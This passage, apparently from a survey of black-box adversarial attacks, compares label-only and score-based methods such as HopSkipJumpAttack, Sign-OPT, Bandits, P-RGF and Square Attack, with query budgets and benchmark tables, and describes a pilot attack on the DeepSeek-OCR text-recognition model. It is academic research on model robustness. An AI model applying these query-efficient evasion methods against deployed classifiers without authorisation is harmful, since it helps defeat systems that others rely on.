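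Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's final distortions were comparable to those of white-box attacks, and smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that this test ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single weight c, without searching for a good one. When they included the search, the white-box attack reached an average L2 distortion of 1.94 on ImageNet, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

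### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues use the labels to measure r(θ), the distance from the original image x₀ to the nearest adversarial image in direction θ. A small change to θ usually changes r only a little, so the attacker can minimize r with the same random-direction estimator that score-based attacks use.

To measure r(θ), the attacker moves along θ until the label changes and then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Each measurement takes many queries. The attack estimates the gradient of r from 20 Gaussian directions, with β = 0.005, and searches for a good step length at each iteration. Unlike the Boundary Attack, it has a convergence guarantee. If r is smooth, the number of iterations needed to reach a point with a small gradient grows in proportion to d.

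On 100 ImageNet images, the new attack's average L2 distortion was 6.98 after 71,100 queries, 4.71 after 127,086 and 3.11 after 237,342. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407 queries. The improvement was larger on MNIST, where the new attack reached a smaller distortion than the Boundary Attack with about a third as many queries. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than the Boundary Attack at about 141,000 queries.

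The method works even on classifiers that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps, and found adversarial examples with small distortions using about 30,000 queries.

### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, removed most of the cost of measuring r. Suppose the boundary lies 4.0 away along θ. To test a slightly different direction, the attacker submits the image 4.0 away along that one. If it is adversarial, the boundary there is at most 4.0 away and the new direction is at least as good. Otherwise the new direction is worse. One query therefore gives the sign of the slope, though not its size, and Sign-OPT adds up the random directions with these signs:

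g = sign(s₁)u₁ + sign(s₂)u₂ + … + sign(s_q)u_q,

where sᵢ is the slope of r along uᵢ. ZO-signSGD, by contrast, takes the sign of every coordinate of the finished estimate.

For uniform directions with q much smaller than d, dropping the sizes of the slopes lowers the estimate's typical cosine with the gradient from √(q/d) to √(2q/πd), a loss of about 20%. Measuring 57% more directions makes up for this. Using one query per direction is still clearly worthwhile, since measuring each distance can take tens of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier label-only attacks, which typically used more than 20,000 per image. They also tried a more elaborate method, recovering the gradient from the signs with a support vector machine, and found that it performed about equally well.

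*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) applies a similar estimator directly to the image. A binary search first brings the image to the boundary. The attacker then samples directions uniformly, moves the image a short way in each, and submits the results to the classifier. The attacker adds up the directions that gave adversarial images and subtracts those that did not. The sum points into the adversarial region, roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker moves the image a step in that direction, then uses another binary search to bring it back towards the original.

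The binary search always stops slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the probes tend to be adversarial. HopSkipJumpAttack subtracts the average answer from each answer to reduce the resulting variation. It uses 100√t directions in iteration t, so 20,000 queries are enough for about 40 iterations.

The probe length is the current image's distance from the original, divided by d. When a 224 × 224 ImageNet image is 10 units from the original, a probe changes each pixel value by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. Like AutoZOOM, the attack therefore assumes that the target accepts much finer changes than an 8-bit image file can store.

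Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the attack with its predecessors on 100 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distortion after a fixed number of queries.

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Distance-to-boundary attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
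| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.9 | 71.8 | 38.8 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJumpAttack had the lowest distortion throughout. Among the older attacks, the Boundary Attack had lower distortion than the distance-to-boundary attack after 20,000 queries, whereas Cheng, Le and colleagues had found the opposite after about 125,000. In their tests, the Boundary Attack had an average distortion of 5.98 after 123,407 queries, more than twice the median that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured after 20,000. Comparing an average with a median may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the set-ups differed too.

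The binary search, the gradient estimate at the boundary and dimension reduction are older than the research on adversarial examples. *SurFree* (2021) traces them to work from 1997 onwards on removing watermarks from images, and describes HopSkipJumpAttack as very similar to one of those methods, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. *ADBA* (2024) further reduces the number of queries the searches need by comparing the images in two directions at the same distance from the original. If only one image is adversarial, its direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

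### Attacking a text-recognition system

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, use random directions to attack DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads an image of a page and returns its text. The attacker sees only the returned text, which can vary in length and has no fixed set of labels. The loss is a similarity score between two texts, which is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they have little in common. The attacker tries to reduce the similarity to the original transcription in an untargeted attack, or to increase the similarity to a chosen text in a targeted one.

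Each iteration queries the system on both sides of the current image along four Gaussian directions, takes an Adam step and submits the updated image once, using nine queries. With 20 iterations and one initial query, an attack takes at most 181 queries per page. The system rounds each image to 8 bits and compresses it as a JPEG before reading it, which could erase a very short probe. Sun and colleagues therefore choose the probe length by testing several sizes, up to four brightness levels per pixel value.

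The pilot results are weak. None of the nine pages in the untargeted test reached the success threshold of 0.05 similarity or less, and the targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the output. The most dramatic result came from a demonstration page outside the test, where the model began repeating itself and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters.

Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step does not depend on the image size, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the image grows. For a page with a million pixel values, an estimate combining all 80 directions of a complete attack would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.009 with the true gradient, even if that gradient stayed fixed throughout. Adam's first step moves almost every value by 0.03, nearly the whole L-infinity limit of 8/255, in a direction that is close to random. Ordinary noise of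 the same size might therefore do similar damage. Sun and colleagues planned to compare the attack with noise, blur and JPEG compression but had not completed those tests.

### Query budgets by access, goal and norm

Hiding the scores protects a classifier much more against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack, which doesn't use scores, reached a median L-infinity distortion of 0.057 after 1,000 untargeted queries. NES, which does, averaged 1,335 queries on the same architecture with a distortion limit of 0.05. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack's distortion was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, while NES with full scores needed a median of 11,550 queries on Inception-v3 with a limit of 0.05.

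In the table below, the score-based attacks and all three versions of NES targeted Inception-v3, and the other label-only attacks targeted ResNet-50. "Minimized" means the attack had no fixed distortion limit.

| Target returns | Goal | Norm | Attack | Queries per image | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Targeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | NES | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% success | Ilyas and colleagues |
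| All scores | Targeted | L2, minimized | AutoZOOM-BiLIN | 14,229 (average, first success) | 100% success | Tu and colleagues |
| All scores | Untargeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | ZO-signSGD | 927 (average) | 89.4% success | Wang |
| All scores | Untargeted | L-infinity, 0.2 | Natural gradient | 582 (average) | 97% success | Zhao and colleagues |
| All scores | Untargeted | L2, minimized | AutoZOOM-BiLIN | 1,695 (average, first success) | 100% success | Tu and colleagues |
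| Top label and score | Targeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | NES from a target image | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% success | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Label | Targeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | NES with noisy copies | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Label | Targeted | L-infinity, minimized | HopSkipJumpAttack | 20,000 | Median distortion 0.091 | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright |
| Label | Targeted | L2, minimized | HopSkipJumpAttack | 20,000 | Median distortion 11.0 | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright |
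| Label | Untargeted | L-infinity, minimized | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,000 | Median distortion 0.057 | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright |
| Label | Untargeted | L2, minimized | HopSkipJumpAttack | 20,000 | Median distortion 0.84 | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright |
| Label | Untargeted | L2, minimized | Distance to boundary | 237,342 (average) | Average distortion 3.11 | Cheng, Le and colleagues |
| Label | Untargeted | L2, minimized | Boundary Attack | 1.2 million (average) | Run to convergence | Brendel and colleagues |
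| Text | Untargeted | L-infinity, 8/255 | Random directions on DeepSeek-OCR | 181 at most | 0 of 9 pages | Sun and colleagues |

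## Comparisons with biased and prior-guided sampling

Uniform sampling is the best policy only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. AutoZOOM's decoder already exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Several other attacks use prior knowledge more explicitly, drawing on earlier gradients, neighbouring pixels or a surrogate model, and most of the papers that introduced them include comparisons with uninformed sampling.

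### Earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

The attack in *Prior Convictions*, usually called Bandits, keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. In each round, the attacker draws a random Gaussian vector u and forms two perturbed estimates, v + ru and v − ru, where r sets the size of the perturbation. The attacker then moves the image a short way along each estimate and submits both results, which takes two queries per round. If one estimate raised the loss more, the attacker shifts v towards it in proportion to the difference. The attacker then moves the image a step along the updated v and keeps v for the next round.

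When the loss is locally linear, v cancels in the difference between the two query results, leaving only the slope along u. The update therefore adds the same slope-weighted random direction that AutoZOOM computes. Bandits benefits from earlier steps by keeping old measurements. AutoZOOM also does this to a degree, because Adam averages roughly the last ten estimates. Under an L2 limit, Bandits keeps adding to v without reducing the weight of older directions.

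Old measurements stay useful only while the gradient changes slowly. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients, and a clear correlation even across steps with an L2 length of 4.0, which they describe as a typical limit for a whole perturbation. But the similarity may not last many steps. If the gradient changed in a random direction at each step, a cosine of 0.9 between successive gradients would fall to about 0.35 between gradients ten steps apart.

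To test how similar the gradient is at nearby pixels, Ilyas and colleagues took the gradient for each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged it over square tiles. The averaged gradient still had a fairly high cosine with the original, even with large tiles. Bandits can therefore store v on a coarse grid, with one number per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels, or about 7,500 numbers for Inception-v3. If the gradient stayed constant, 500 accumulated directions would give a cosine of about 0.25 with the gradient on that grid, compared with only 0.04 in the full image space.

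Ilyas and colleagues compared Bandits with NES in untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3 and a cap of 10,000 queries. They tuned both attacks. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Average queries, L-infinity | Failures, L-infinity | Average queries, L2 | Failures, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
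| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

These averages understate the advantage of Bandits, because those for Bandits include difficult images on which NES failed. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES used about 3,570 queries per image under L-infinity and Bandits with both priors used about 1,530. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries under L-infinity and 999 under L2, or 2.5 and 2.9 times fewer than NES. The paper's text gives some larger ratios, including a fivefold saving under L2 and six times fewer failures under L-infinity, but its table supports 2.9 and 4.8 for these.

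The settings that worked on Inception-v3 did not suit every network. On VGG-16 under L2, Bandits used fewer queries than NES on average (594 versus 1,244) but failed on more images (17.2% versus 11.6%).

### Sampling around a surrogate's gradient

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free). Like the ordinary RGF estimator, P-RGF averages random directions, each weighted by the slope along it, but it biases the sampling towards a surrogate model's gradient.

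To decide how far they should lean, Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive the estimator's error for any distribution of unit-length directions. Let C be the average of uuᵀ over the random directions u, and G the true gradient. Then GᵀCG is the average squared slope along a direction. With a very short probe and the best scaling factor b, the average squared error is

‖G‖² − (GᵀCG)² / [ (1 − 1/q) · GᵀC²G + (1/q) · GᵀCG ].

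The formula follows because the estimate has mean CG and its mean squared length is the expression in square brackets. For uniform directions, C is the identity matrix divided by d, and the formula reduces to the error derived earlier for uniform sampling.

Because every direction has length 1, the diagonal entries of C always add up to 1. The attacker can thus think of C as a fixed budget to divide among perpendicular axes. P-RGF gives a share w of it to the surrogate's normalized gradient v and divides the rest equally among the other axes. The attacker can do this by drawing

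u = √w · v + √(1 − w) · r,

where r is a uniform direction perpendicular to v. Uniform sampling corresponds to w = 1/d.

The best share, λ*, depends on α, the cosine between v and the true gradient. (It is unrelated to AutoZOOM's weight λ.) If α is negative, the attacker first reverses v. Then:

- λ* = 0 if α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2). The surrogate is worse than a random direction, so the attacker avoids it.
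- λ* = 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). The attacker uses v as the estimate and draws no random directions.
- In between, λ* = (1 − α²)[α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1] / [2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1].

For Inception-v3, with d = 268,203 and q = 50, the threshold for λ* = 1 is α² = 99/268,301, or a cosine of 0.0192. A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.02 therefore makes the 50 random directions unnecessary for that step, even though it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Fifty uniform directions would typically reach a cosine of only 0.0137. Just below the threshold, λ* falls quickly, to about 0.32 at a cosine of 0.019 and 0.025 at 0.015.

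The attacker does not know α but can estimate it much more easily than the gradient. One query gives the slope along v, which is α times the gradient's length. To estimate the length, P-RGF measures slopes along ten uniform directions, averages their squares, multiplies by d and takes the square root. With ten directions, the result is typically off by about 22%. The attack re-estimates the length only once every ten steps, so a step that uses v alone takes about three queries instead of more than 50.

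P-RGF can also exploit the similarity between pixels by drawing its random directions on a 50 × 50 × 3 grid and enlarging them. This makes the queries more informative, so a better surrogate is needed to replace them. If the part of the gradient that the grid can express is half as long as the full gradient, the threshold cosine rises from 0.019 to about 0.057.

### Results on undefended networks

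Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a cap of 10,000 queries. An attack succeeded if it changed the label with an L2 distortion of no more than √(0.001d), or 16.4 for Inception-v3. The RGF and P-RGF attacks used q = 50. The averages again exclude failed attacks.

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Inception-v3, success | Inception-v3, average queries | ResNet-50, success | ResNet-50, average queries |
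|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | Decoder | 85.4% | 2,443 | 94.8% | 2,065 |
| NES | None | 95.5% | 1,718 | 98.4% | 969 |
| Uniform RGF | None | 97.7% | 1,309 | 99.6% | 673 |
| Bandits | Earlier gradients | 92.4% | 1,560 | 96.2% | 1,076 |
| Bandits | Earlier gradients, pixels | 97.2% | 874 | 96.8% | 512 |
| RGF on the grid | Pixels | 99.1% | 910 | 99.7% | 429 |
| P-RGF | Surrogate | 98.1% | 745 | 99.6% | 265 |
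| P-RGF on the grid | Surrogate, pixels | 99.1% | 649 | 99.6% | 232 |

On Inception-v3, the surrogate cut the average number of queries by 43%, the pixel grid cut it by 30%, and the two together cut it by half. Success rates rose only slightly because uniform sampling already succeeded on nearly every image. The surrogate cut the average by 56% on VGG-16 and by 61% on ResNet-50, perhaps because the surrogate is a deeper network of the same family as ResNet-50.

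An attacker without a surrogate still gets much of the benefit by sampling uniformly on the pixel grid, which requires no second network or training data. On Inception-v3, this took 910 queries, and adding the surrogate reduced the number to 649.

Bandits looks weaker in the same table than in the original comparison. With earlier gradients alone, it did worse than uniform RGF on both measures. When it also used the similarity between pixels, it needed almost as many queries as uniform RGF on the grid and failed more often. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from this similarity, which any uniform attack can exploit.

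Part of the large drop in failures that Ilyas and colleagues reported is also due to the high failure rate of their NES baseline, 22.2%. When Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran NES on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and the same query cap, it failed on only 12.5% of the images. Uniform RGF failed on 5.6% and Bandits with both priors on 5.3%, though Bandits needed fewer queries on average (1,099 versus 1,565).

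### Why AutoZOOM trailed uniform sampling

AutoZOOM came last on Inception-v3, where it failed on 14.6% of the images, against 2.3% for uniform RGF in the full image space. Its successful attacks took almost twice as many queries as uniform RGF's on Inception-v3 and three times as many on ResNet-50. Reducing the dimension is unlikely to be the cause, since uniform RGF did better on a small grid than in the full space. AutoZOOM's usual grid is coarser, with 3,072 numbers instead of 7,500, but the attack succeeded on every ImageNet photograph in Tu and colleagues' untargeted tests.

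A more likely cause is that AutoZOOM minimizes distortion, whereas RGF and P-RGF stay within the distortion limit throughout. AutoZOOM may first cause a wrong label at a distortion well above 16.4, and it then needs more queries to reduce that distortion.

In Tu and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, AutoZOOM-BiLIN needed an average of 4,639 queries to get below a distortion threshold equivalent to a total of roughly 13. Cheng, Dong and colleagues set a slightly looser limit and left out attacks that needed more than 10,000 queries, so an average of 2,443 is plausible.

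AutoZOOM's published schedule is also poorly suited to a cap of 10,000 queries. It adjusts λ every 1,000 iterations, which take 5,000 queries with four directions per estimate, so λ can be halved only once or twice before the budget runs out.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues do not say whether they used that schedule. They give the settings for their own attacks but not AutoZOOM's decoder, starting λ or number of directions, and they leave AutoZOOM out of their L-infinity tests. The comparison shows that AutoZOOM, as they ran it, is a poor choice when distortion is strictly limited and few queries are allowed. It is weak evidence about the gradient estimator, because AutoZOOM and uniform RGF use the same one and differ mainly in the search space, the number of directions and how they use the estimate.

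### Biasing a label-only attack

The Boundary Attack, which sees only labels, can use prior knowledge too. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, changed how it draws the sideways steps, in three ways:

- **Smooth noise.** The attack draws Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, instead of treating each pixel independently.
- **A mask.** It multiplies the step at each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original, then rescales the step to its former length. Pixels that already match the original hardly change, so the attack does not have to undo changes there later.
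- **A surrogate.** It mixes in the gradient of another network, after removing the part that points towards or away from the original image. The attacker sets the weight of this gradient by hand, and Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

Brunner and colleagues tested every combination in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Each attack started from the target-class validation image closest to the original. Because this starting image already has the target label, they counted an attack as successful when the L2 distance to the original fell below 25.89, which is the distance produced by changing every coordinate by 0.05.

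| Biases in use | Success after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 15,000 | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 33% | – |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 38% | – |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% | – |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 49% | – |
| Smooth noise | 8% | 31% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Smooth noise and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 60% | 10,277 |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
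| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% | 5,432 |

Separately, smooth noise, the mask and the surrogate added 24, 11 and 5 percentage points by 15,000 queries. Smooth noise and the mask together added 47 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Adding the surrogate to that pair brought another 5 points but barely changed the median. After 10,000 queries, the pair alone was slightly ahead, at 72% against 69% with the surrogate.

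An ordinary transfer attack based on the weak surrogate succeeded on only 9% of the images, so even a small gain is useful evidence that a model too poor for direct transfer can still help an attacker. This test does not show that surrogates matter little in label-only attacks, because Brunner and colleagues deliberately used a standard network without adapting it.

They also compared their median of 5,432 queries with the 11,550 that NES needed when it had access to all the scores. This comparison favours their attack because NES had to keep every coordinate within 0.05 of its original value, while an attack with an L2 limit can change some coordinates much more if it changes others less.

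HopSkipJumpAttack is a stronger uninformed attack than the original Boundary Attack, but its median targeted distortion on ResNet-50 was still 38.8 after 5,000 queries. After 5,432 queries, the biased Boundary Attack had reduced the distortion of half its images to below 25.89, even though its network took larger inputs, which tend to make distances longer. This suggests that the biased attack reduces distortion faster early on, but the results come from different networks and starting images.

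### When a prior misleads the attack

A biased distribution is worse than a uniform one if the attacker relies too much on a poor surrogate. Suppose the surrogate gradient v has a cosine of only 0.005 with the true gradient, and the attacker gives it half the budget, so that w = 0.5. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, the error formula predicts a typical cosine of 0.0057 for the estimate, less than half the 0.0137 from uniform sampling. Every direction contains so much of v that the estimate follows v, regardless of the other slopes.

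Cheng, Dong and colleagues observed this effect in their attacks. Under the L-infinity limit on Inception-v3, P-RGF with a constant w = 0.5 succeeded on 85.4% of images, compared with 94.4% for uniform RGF. Replacing the constant weight with λ* raised the success rate to 93.8%, with an average of 979 queries, compared with 1,565 for uniform RGF. On the pixel grid under L2, a constant weight of 0.5 raised the average number of queries from 910 to 1,047.

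The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient fell over the iterations, and the average λ* fell with it, so no constant weight could match λ* throughout an attack. The similarity may fall because the early steps exploit what the two networks have in common, leaving an image on which their gradients differ more. P-RGF can adjust the weight because it keeps measuring α, and its estimates stayed closer to the true gradient than the surrogate's gradient did.

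The label-only results show similar failures on individual images. In one attack on a picture of a cello, the surrogate bias alone led to more distortion than no bias, though combining all three biases led to 88% less distortion than no bias. Brunner and colleagues' attack keeps its surrogate weight constant, so it cannot use query results to reduce the surrogate's influence when the surrogate becomes useless.

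Keeping the prior and the random measurements separate is an easier remedy than choosing λ*. In a variant of P-RGF, Cheng, Dong and colleagues compute an ordinary uniform estimate and average it with the surrogate's gradient, weighting each roughly in proportion to its cosine with the true gradient. On Inception-v3 under L2, this variant succeeded on 97.9% of images with an average of 735 queries, almost the same as P-RGF. It was also less sensitive to a bad weight. With equal weights it averaged 958 queries, compared with 1,119 for P-RGF with w = 0.5.

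### Measuring the prior separately

The 2021 convergence analysis by Cheng, Wu and Zhu provides a guarantee for an estimator that keeps the two apart. The attacker measures the slope along the prior direction p, then along q random directions perpendicular to p and to each other, and adds up the results:

g = (G · p)p + (G · u₁)u₁ + … + (G · u_q)u_q.

Its squared cosine with the gradient averages

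α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1).

This is never less than q/d, the value for q perpendicular random directions without a prior. A useless prior therefore wastes one query per step but does no other harm. The attacker does not need to estimate α, because a poor prior has a small slope and contributes little to the sum.

The calculation below compares this estimator with P-RGF for Inception-v3 and q = 50. Uniform sampling would give a cosine of 0.0137 in every row.

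| Surrogate's cosine α | λ* | Cosine of P-RGF's estimate | Cosine with the prior measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0203 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |

Measuring the prior separately always gives a better estimate than P-RGF does, so λ* is optimal only among P-RGF's biased distributions. P-RGF still has the advantage of a rule for when to stop querying. At a cosine of 0.05, the 50 random directions raise the squared cosine by only 7%, which hardly justifies more than 50 queries when a step along the surrogate's gradient takes about three.

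Cheng, Wu and Zhu turn the cosine result into a convergence guarantee for smooth convex losses. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and R bounds the distance to the minimum from any point with a loss no higher than the starting one, the expected excess loss after T steps of the best length is at most

2LR²d / [q(T + 1)],

whatever the prior. A good prior lowers the bound. They leave losses that are not convex, such as a classifier's, to future work, so for image attacks the theory is a reason to expect safety from bad priors, not a proof of it.

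They also analyse the case where p is the previous gradient estimate, whose usefulness depends on the step length. A step of the best length, 1/L, may make all the progress available in that direction, leaving no guarantee that the old estimate is aligned with the next gradient. With steps half as long, the previous direction is guaranteed to keep at least a quarter of its squared cosine with the gradient, and with steps a fiftieth as long, at least 96%. Shorter steps make slower progress but give the attacker a better prior, and the two effects roughly cancel. Over a wide range of shorter steps, the proved bound matches that for uniform sampling with the best step length up to a constant factor, which is about 3.6 for q = 20.

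Targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images show this robustness to step size. With uniform sampling, halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596. When the attack reused its last estimate, the same change raised the median only from 484 to 572, and another halving raised it to 704. At 0.2, the better of the two step sizes tested with uniform sampling, reusing the last estimate reduced the median by 38%. The analysis suggests this saving would shrink if longer steps were practical.

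### Reusing old queries

The previous estimate summarizes old queries, but an attacker can also store the queries themselves. ZoAR, the method from *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, keeps the random directions and losses from the last N iterations. Its estimate is

g = [ (y₁ − ȳ)u₁ + … + (yₙ − ȳ)uₙ ] / [β(n − 1)],

where y₁ to yₙ are the n stored losses and ȳ is their average. The ordinary estimator subtracts the loss at the current image, which takes an extra query. Subtracting the average makes that query unnecessary and reduces the random variation in the estimate.

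The table gives the number of iterations before the first successful attack on an MNIST classifier, averaged over five runs for each of two update rules. R-AdaZO, a variant of adaptive momentum, already smooths out much of the noise in the estimates.

| Update rule | Ordinary estimator | Averaged loss, no stored queries | Averaged loss and stored queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 |
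| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 |

Changing what the attacker subtracts nearly halved the number of iterations with both ZO-AdaMM and R-AdaZO. Storing old queries then cut the remaining iterations by two thirds with ZO-AdaMM but by less than a third with R-AdaZO, so old queries evidently provide much of the same benefit as good momentum. AutoZOOM uses Adam, so it would probably gain something from storing queries, but the sixfold reduction with ZO-AdaMM may overstate how much.

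Reusing old queries introduces a bias, because ZoAR estimates the average of the last N gradients instead of the current one. According to the published error bound, storing more queries reduces the random error, while longer steps increase the bias from old gradients.

Very short probes also cause a problem for ZoAR's method of comparing losses measured around different images, because the loss changes from one image to the next even without a probe. If it falls by 0.01 between two iterations, dividing by AutoZOOM's β of about 0.0000037 gives a false slope of about 2,700. The error bound also grows as β shrinks. Reusing past measurements in AutoZOOM would therefore require much longer probes, or storing slopes instead of losses, as Adam's running average in effect does.

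*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two ideas to curvature. Its method, ZoVH, uses one set of queries to estimate both the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes from point to point. It then takes shorter steps where the loss curves sharply and longer steps where it is flatter. As in the natural-gradient attack, each step is a weighted sum of the sampled directions, so the attacker doesn't need to construct the full matrix but learns nothing about directions outside the sample.

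In attacks on an MNIST classifier, ZoVH without stored queries succeeded in a third as many iterations as the ordinary estimator, and storing queries reduced the number further. Qiu and colleagues report a larger speedup, averaging 22-fold, on four synthetic test functions, which are much more regular than a classifier's loss. The attack experiments for ZoAR and ZoVH both use small grey images and count iterations instead of queries, so they do not show how many queries reuse would save on ImageNet, where using the pixel grid and a surrogate already eliminates many of them.

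## Independent benchmarks and attacks that skip gradient estimation

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who were introducing one of the attacks and had good reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) instead compares 29 query-based attacks on shared sets of images and networks, with results updated in 2025. Some of these attacks never estimate a gradient, and under an L-infinity limit the best of these need far fewer queries than NES.

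### Keeping or rejecting a change

SimBA, the simplest of these attacks, changes one coordinate at a time and keeps only the changes that help. When the loss is locally linear, either raising or lowering a coordinate helps, so SimBA uses one query on half of the coordinates and two on the rest, an average of 1.5.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a review of 20 black-box attacks, describes how Square Attack changes whole patches of an image under an L-infinity limit of ε. The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full ε. At each later step, the attacker picks a random square, draws a new sign for each colour inside it, and keeps the new square if the loss improves. Every coordinate therefore stays as far from its original value as the limit allows, as it is after a full step of the fast gradient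 sign method. Under an L2 limit, the attacker adds pairs of neighbouring squares with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre.

Mahmood and Rathbun explain that square patches affect convolutional networks particularly strongly. The choice of shape therefore uses prior knowledge, as does the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. SimBA makes no such assumption when it changes single pixels.

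NES uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient before each step. These queries test changes too small to make progress themselves, and NES doesn't check whether the step it then takes has helped. In SimBA and Square Attack, each query tests a full-sized step, which the attacker keeps if it helps.

By a rough calculation, randomly changing signs can lower the loss about eight times as much per query as NES. The calculation assumes that the loss is locally linear and that its slopes are independent and normally distributed. With the published settings, NES lowers the loss by about 0.0008 times the gradient's length per query. The random attack starts with every coordinate randomly raised or lowered by 0.05, then draws new random signs for 5% of the coordinates and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. Half of these changes help, and the average reduction, counting rejected changes as zero,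 is about 0.0063 times the gradient's length per query.

NES could also take larger steps, but almost half the coordinates in each step move the wrong way, and a step across the whole permitted range would erase earlier progress. An attacker who rejects bad changes keeps that progress and so can take large steps. The advantage shrinks during the attack, because a random change is less likely to improve a perturbation that already matches most of the gradient's signs.

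The attacker does not learn more about the gradient from each query this way. After n queries on a linear loss, SimBA's total change typically has a cosine of about 0.65√(n/d) with the gradient, compared with about 0.71√(n/d) for the NES estimate. Under an L2 limit, only the direction of the perturbation matters in this simple case, so the two attacks should perform about equally well. This fits *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023). They conclude that gradient estimation works better when the attacker wants the smallest possible distortion, and that attacks without it tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially in L-infinity.

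### What BlackboxBench measured

BlackboxBench has 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran the score-based and label-only attacks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The L-infinity limit was 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, where the target was the class the network ranked in the middle.

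The benchmark's 29 attacks include neither AutoZOOM nor ZOO. The attacks most similar to AutoZOOM are NES and ZO-signSGD, which also average over random directions but search the full image space. *Back in Black* covers only attacks from 2019 onwards, so it also omits AutoZOOM.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the target, Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks that use a surrogate model were the most efficient. MCG came first, with P-RGF close behind. MCG trains a network to generate perturbations, adjusts it to the target using the target's outputs, then passes the result to another attack, such as Square Attack. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods. The ranking isn't fully independent, because Baoyuan Wu, the benchmark's corresponding author, also co-wrote the paper that introduced MCG.

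BlackboxBench's online leaderboard gives exact figures for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average number of queries on ResNet-50, with the median in brackets.

| Attack | How it searches | Untargeted, L-infinity | Untargeted, L2 | Targeted, L-infinity | Targeted, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Averages random directions | 395 (190) | 685 (345) | 2,436 (1,365) | 2,989 (1,236) |
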